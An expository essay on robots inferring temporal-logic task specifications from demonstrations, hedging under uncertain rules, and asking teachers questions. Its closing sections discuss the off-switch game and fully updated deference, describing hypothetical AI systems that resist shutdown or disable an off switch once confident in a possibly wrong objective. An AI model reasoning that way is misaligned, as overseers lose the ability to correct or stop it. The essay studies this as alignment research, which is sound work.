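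Unlike Shah's method, the program needs a model of how actions change the world, which it uses to calculate p. In the experiment, the agent already knew to recharge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The program found exactly that rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. It returned only the most probable formula, not a probability for each candidate. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, adapted a later form of IRL to estimate the probability of each specification.

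In both approaches, many hypotheses fit the same behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity in rewards. A constant reward fits any behavior because it makes all behavior optimal. Rescaling a reward that fits gives another that fits, which is harmless because the best behavior stays the same. Finally, two rewards that really differ can both explain what the demonstrator did in one environment but make different actions optimal in a new one. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several rewards typically still fit even with infinite data.

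Formulas have no scale, but a formula that is always true fits every demonstration, just as a constant reward does. Every acceptable run also satisfies every formula looser than the right one, so acceptable demonstrations can count against a formula that is too strict but not one that is too loose. Only the preference for more clauses lowers the probability of loose formulas, and that preference also leads the machine to mistake the demonstrator's habits for rules. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a similar practice in reward learning, where researchers often add assumptions until the data single out one reward.

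Shah's method keeps a probability distribution over formulas, and IRL can likewise keep one over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) already derived such a distribution from an expert's actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a result by Choi and Kim that acting on the average of the plausible rewards can produce behavior that contradicts the demonstrations. Formulas cannot be averaged this way, so a robot that infers them needs another method of acting on its belief.

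Abbeel and Ng's method required people to supply a list of features. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum of those features with neural networks, which can learn from less processed data. IRL usually also needs a model of the environment or a way to try actions in it. Shah's inference needs neither, but people must supply hand-written propositions, a test for each one, the template and a prior. Designers now have to specify less by hand for IRL than for Shah's method, although a neural network's reward is harder to inspect.

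### Can newer methods supply the propositions?

Shah and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a future version could learn the tests for the propositions along with the formula. Work from 2025 and 2026 has automated parts of this, but most still starts from a vocabulary people choose.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes a program that handles faulty recordings. It allows a limited number of propositions in each recording to be wrong, then looks for the smallest formula that fits the corrected data. This preference for small formulas is the opposite of Shah's. It keeps habits out of the formula but can miss a real rule unless the data include a run that breaks it.

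In Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the program finds a run on which two candidate formulas disagree and has the teacher label it. The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as that a delivery should follow every pickup. In tests with a simulated teacher, 36 target formulas and propositions fixed in advance, the program found every target when it compared all the candidates. When it could construct any run, it needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the first ten. Correct hints cut the number of queries by up to 16%.

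Vision-language models, which process images and text, can automate more of the inference. In *Video2STL* (2026), Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues give such a model a video of a task, and it writes formulas in a temporal logic for continuous signals. The model chooses from a fixed list of predicates such as "near", "grasped" and "released", and must flag anything important that the list lacks. The method then uses successful robot runs to set the numbers, such as how close counts as "near". Across four simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained this way succeeded at some point during 85.8% of attempts, compared with 81.5% with hand-designed rewards and 65.0% with rewards that a language model wrote as code.

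One of the four tasks, standing a peg upright, shows how a poorly fitted test can make a robot fail even with a good formula. The benchmark accepted a peg that the robot was still holding, but the formula from the video also required the robot to let go, which is arguably closer to what a person would want. However, the fitted tolerance for "upright" was wider than the angle at which the peg tips over, so the robot often released the peg too early. The peg was upright at the end of only 5% of attempts.

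Language can widen the vocabulary further. LIMP, a system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), translates instructions into LTL and identifies the objects and places the user describes, so nobody has to list them beforehand. Its guarantee of correct behavior holds only if the translation, the matching of words to objects and the model of the robot's actions are all correct. The user can inspect the translation and a map of the matched objects before the robot moves. Checking propositions this way is less work than writing them, but it still requires someone who can recognize a mistake.

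*LATMOS* (2025) goes furthest, by learning an automaton directly from observations so that nobody has to define propositions. This probably makes it harder for a teacher to check what the robot has learned, because the automaton's states don't have names like "the bowl is in place".

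## Is a robot safer if it stays uncertain about its specification?

*Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications*, a 2019 workshop abstract on Shah's planning work, examines what safety requires when the rules themselves are uncertain. Its example is a driver behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Traffic rules forbid crossing the solid centerline, but crossing it to pass can be safe if the driver does it properly. The abstract treats the rules as a set of candidate formulas with probabilities. Satisfying all of them is sufficient for safety, but not every one is necessary. A car that never passed the cyclist would be safe but not very useful.

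A robot with a belief over formulas therefore needs a criterion for how much of the belief to satisfy. Shah and colleagues offer four in PUnS. Let r(φ) be 1 if a run satisfies the formula φ and −1 if it doesn't, and let P(φ) be the formula's probability. The robot then maximizes one of these scores:

- **Most likely:** r(φ*), where φ* is the single most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** Σ r(φ), which counts every candidate equally.
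- **Minimum regret:** Σ P(φ) r(φ), which weights each candidate by its probability.
- **Chance constrained:** the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, the maximum probability of failure.

Shah and colleagues recommend the maximum coverage criterion when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the formulas come from demonstrations. The other two criteria require less computation.

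In the three-object example, both formulas forbid the fork, and formula A (probability 0.3) adds "plate before bowl" to formula B (probability 0.7). The criteria score three possible runs as follows:

| Run | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bowl alone | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Any run that places the fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

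Two of the criteria don't depend on A here and rank the first two runs equally. The other two rank placing the plate higher. Adding 1 to the minimum-regret score and halving the result gives the probability that the run is acceptable, so a score of 0.4 means 70%. A minimum-regret robot picks the run that the teacher is most likely to accept, according to its belief.

### The table experiment

For the full eight-object table, Shah and colleagues used the belief inferred from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain one they had. The true formula was only the fourth most probable of the 25 candidates. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications*, a poster on the same work by Shah and Shah (2019), gives the top four probabilities as 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20, which leaves about 6% for the other 21 formulas.

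Shah and colleagues trained a robot under three of the criteria, using two values of δ for one of them. They ran each version 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a physical arm.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation | Violations in 20 robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 | 0 |
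| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 | 0 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 | 0 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 | 8 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. The robot that followed it broke the rule in about half of its runs, as it would by tossing a coin. Minimum regret removed nearly all of these errors. (MIT News reported six mistakes, but the paper's table has three.)

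Most of the benefit came from the first few formulas. With δ at 0.1, the robot needed about a seventh of the machine states and made five errors, which is not meaningfully different from making three. With δ at 0.3, it used only the top three formulas. The true formula was not among them if the paper's ranking is right, although the poster ranks it third. The robot still made only 13 errors, presumably because the three formulas together contained all the true ordering rules.

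The more cautious minimum-regret robot varied its behavior less. Of the 6,720 correct orders for the eight objects, it used fewer than half as many as either chance-constrained robot. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and creativity. Variety is useful when something goes wrong. When an object was hidden from the physical robot arm, for example, it placed everything else first and then waited for the object to reappear.

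### Where hedging fails

Hedging works well in the table task because one run can satisfy all the leading candidates. Shah and colleagues also give an example where no single run can do this. An agent can visit several locations, and three candidate formulas describe what it should do. Two, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, forbid location W2 and require a visit somewhere else. The third, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to W2.

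Under minimum regret, the agent goes to W2, for a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though it assigns 20% probability to formulas that forbid this. Under maximum coverage, it instead satisfies the two improbable formulas and ignores the one that is probably right.

Going to W2 is sensible if both kinds of error are equally bad. But suppose the ban exists because people are working there, and breaking it is k times as bad as missing a required visit. Going to W2 then scores 0.8 − 0.2k, while visiting the other places scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the agent should avoid W2 if k is more than 7. None of the four criteria includes k. A designer could add it, but would have to put a number on the harm, and avoiding such numbers was part of the appeal of formulas.

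The chance-constrained criterion limits risk only if the formulas it keeps are compatible. In the W2 example with δ at 0.1, it keeps the formulas with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15, which contradict each other. The agent still goes to W2 and has a 20% chance of failure, twice the maximum that δ is supposed to set.

No criterion protects against the true formula being missing from the candidates, because a run can then score a perfect 1.0 and still be unacceptable. The simulation that produced three errors in 20,000 included the true formula among the candidates.

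Hedging can also waste effort when nothing goes wrong. In the three-object example, the robot always fetches the plate. If B is the true formula, this step is unnecessary, but the robot will repeat it at every meal because its belief doesn't change while it works. Shah and colleagues propose having the robot ask.

### Asking the teacher

The robot asks by performing the task and letting the teacher judge the result. It chooses the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%. In the three-object example, plate then bowl is certain to be acceptable and any run with the fork is certain not to be, so neither would teach the robot anything. Placing only the bowl has a 70% chance of being acceptable, so the robot does that. If the teacher accepts the result, B becomes much more probable, and if the teacher rejects it, A does. The program produces this behavior by temporarily setting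 the reward to 1 for ending in the chosen outcome, 0 for the steps on the way there and −1 for anything else.

Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation, using 200 random true formulas for each number of questions from one to six. Three robots each began with two demonstrations. One then asked questions chosen by the 50% rule, another performed random actions for the teacher to judge, and the third received more demonstrations. The robot that used the 50% rule ended up closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of questions. The robot that had only demonstrations became about as certain but was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made it confident in a formula that was too strict.

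In the research statement, Shah reports that the questioning robot found the true formula with near certainty after eight runs, while a robot with 50 demonstrations struggled to do as well. In *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, Shah and Shah (2020) also tried a simpler kind of question, based on changing only the most likely formula, but it left the robot less certain than the 50% rule did.

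The method was then tested with real people, 15 of whom taught the robot in the laboratory and 12 remotely. Each gave two demonstrations, judged three queries and then watched three test runs. For 21 of them, the task was to place five objects with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl stacked in order. The other six taught a task in which the dinner plate and bowl were required, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

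The robot set the table correctly in all 81 test runs. Its most probable formula was exactly right for only 14 of the 21 people in the first group and two of the six in the second, so it succeeded for 11 people even though its best guess was wrong. Hedging may explain some of these successes, but a wrong guess that only adds an unnecessary rule still produces a correct table. The study had no comparison group that taught without queries, so it doesn't show how much the queries helped. Even with no failures, 81 runs cannot rule out an error rate of a few percent.

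Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's demonstrations are always acceptable and the teacher's verdicts always correct. A wrong verdict could seriously mislead the robot, because it asks about the points on which its leading candidate specifications disagree. In the thesis, Shah relaxes a different assumption, that teachers choose informative examples. Shah lets the robot decide whether to request a demonstration or a verdict, and finds that it can still reach the true specification when the teacher doesn't select examples helpfully.

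Asking is less useful when people disagree. Shah and Shah note that there is often no single correct specification, and in that case a verdict shows only what one person wants. Asking by performing the task can also be dangerous, because the most informative run has a substantial chance of being unacceptable. An unacceptable run is harmless with dishes, but a car that is unsure whether it may cross the centerline should not find out by crossing it. It would have to show the maneuver in a simulation first.

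### Caution in value learning

In value learning, a machine learns what people want instead of being given a fixed objective, and its uncertainty about what they want is also meant to make it cautious. Inverse reward design is one such method.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will drive over grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. The robot works out which true rewards would have made the written reward a good choice on the training maps, rather than taking the written reward literally. Those maps contain no lava, so rewards that penalize lava fit as well as rewards that don't. The robot samples several of the possible rewards and plans for the worst of them, so it drives around the lava.

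Whether uncertainty makes a robot safer depends on how the robot plans. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, a robot that maximizes expected reward acts as if it were certain of the average reward. Suppose a shortcut saves 5 points but crosses unknown terrain, which is worth 10, 0 or −10 points with equal probability. The terrain is worth 0 on average, so this robot takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case assumes −10 and goes around.

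Minimum regret is also an expected value. Once the program has compiled the belief into a reward machine, the robot maximizes a single fixed score, as a robot with no uncertainty would. It looks cautious at the dinner table because the run that satisfies every candidate formula has the highest score. In the W2 example no such run exists, and the caution disappears. Planning for the worst formula would not help there, because every run violates at least one candidate and so has a worst-case score of −1.

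In simulated grid worlds, the robot with inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Like Shah, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. The method still needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, just as PUnS needs the right candidate formulas.

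### Would an uncertain machine let people switch it off?

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let itself be switched off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

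In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the game. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Even if the range is −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90% sure she will like the hotel, asking is worth slightly more than booking at once, 40.5 compared with 40.

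Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, if the person approves exactly those actions that benefit them, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

This result may not hold if the answers are unreliable. Suppose the assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with probability q. In the first example, asking is worth 18 − 26q, so it is better until q reaches about 31%. In the second, asking is worth 40.5 − 41q, so booking without asking becomes better at an error rate of just over 1%. The more confident the robot is, the lower the error rate needed to remove its reason to defer. Sometimes that is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

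Shah's robot has no comparable incentive. It asks questions because it is programmed to, and its normal reward gives it no reason to accept an interruption. The planning problem doesn't include an off switch, so the experiments cannot show whether the robot would protect or disable one.

### What if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things?

MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised the main objection to the research program of CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI has a reason to consult people about the color because it is unsure which one they prefer, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

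A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine began with a wrong prior, or a wrong model of how people's behavior reflects their wishes, it may by then be confident in the wrong objective and treat attempts to stop it as human error. A machine that foresees this could resist shutdown even earlier, to protect its chance to learn and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and decide for itself.

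One reply is that once a machine has learned the right objective, it no longer needs to defer, so designers should focus on getting the learning right. Critics answer that deference was supposed to protect people in case the learning went wrong. The critics seem right. Uncertainty can protect against mistakes that the machine's hypotheses cover, such as the wrong color, but not against a mistake that all the hypotheses share.

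Better planning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Neth notes that agents that give special weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid free information because it could mislead them. The worst-case planning that keeps a robot out of lava might therefore also weaken its reason to ask. Neth adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and that an agent that expects to update imperfectly can sometimes rationally refuse information.

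More communication isn't a reliable remedy either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the off-switch game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* where the AI and the person each know things the other doesn't. Letting them exchange messages never lowers the payoff they can achieve, but adding limited communication can mean that the AI defers less under the best strategy.

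*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a robot to leave its off switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference requires both well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are informative, and that it weakens if either is missing.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. In the W2 example, they could rank the ban above every required visit, so a 20% chance that the ban is real would keep the agent away. Somebody would still have to decide which rules deserve that priority. If too many improbable bans received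 it, the robot might be unable to do anything.
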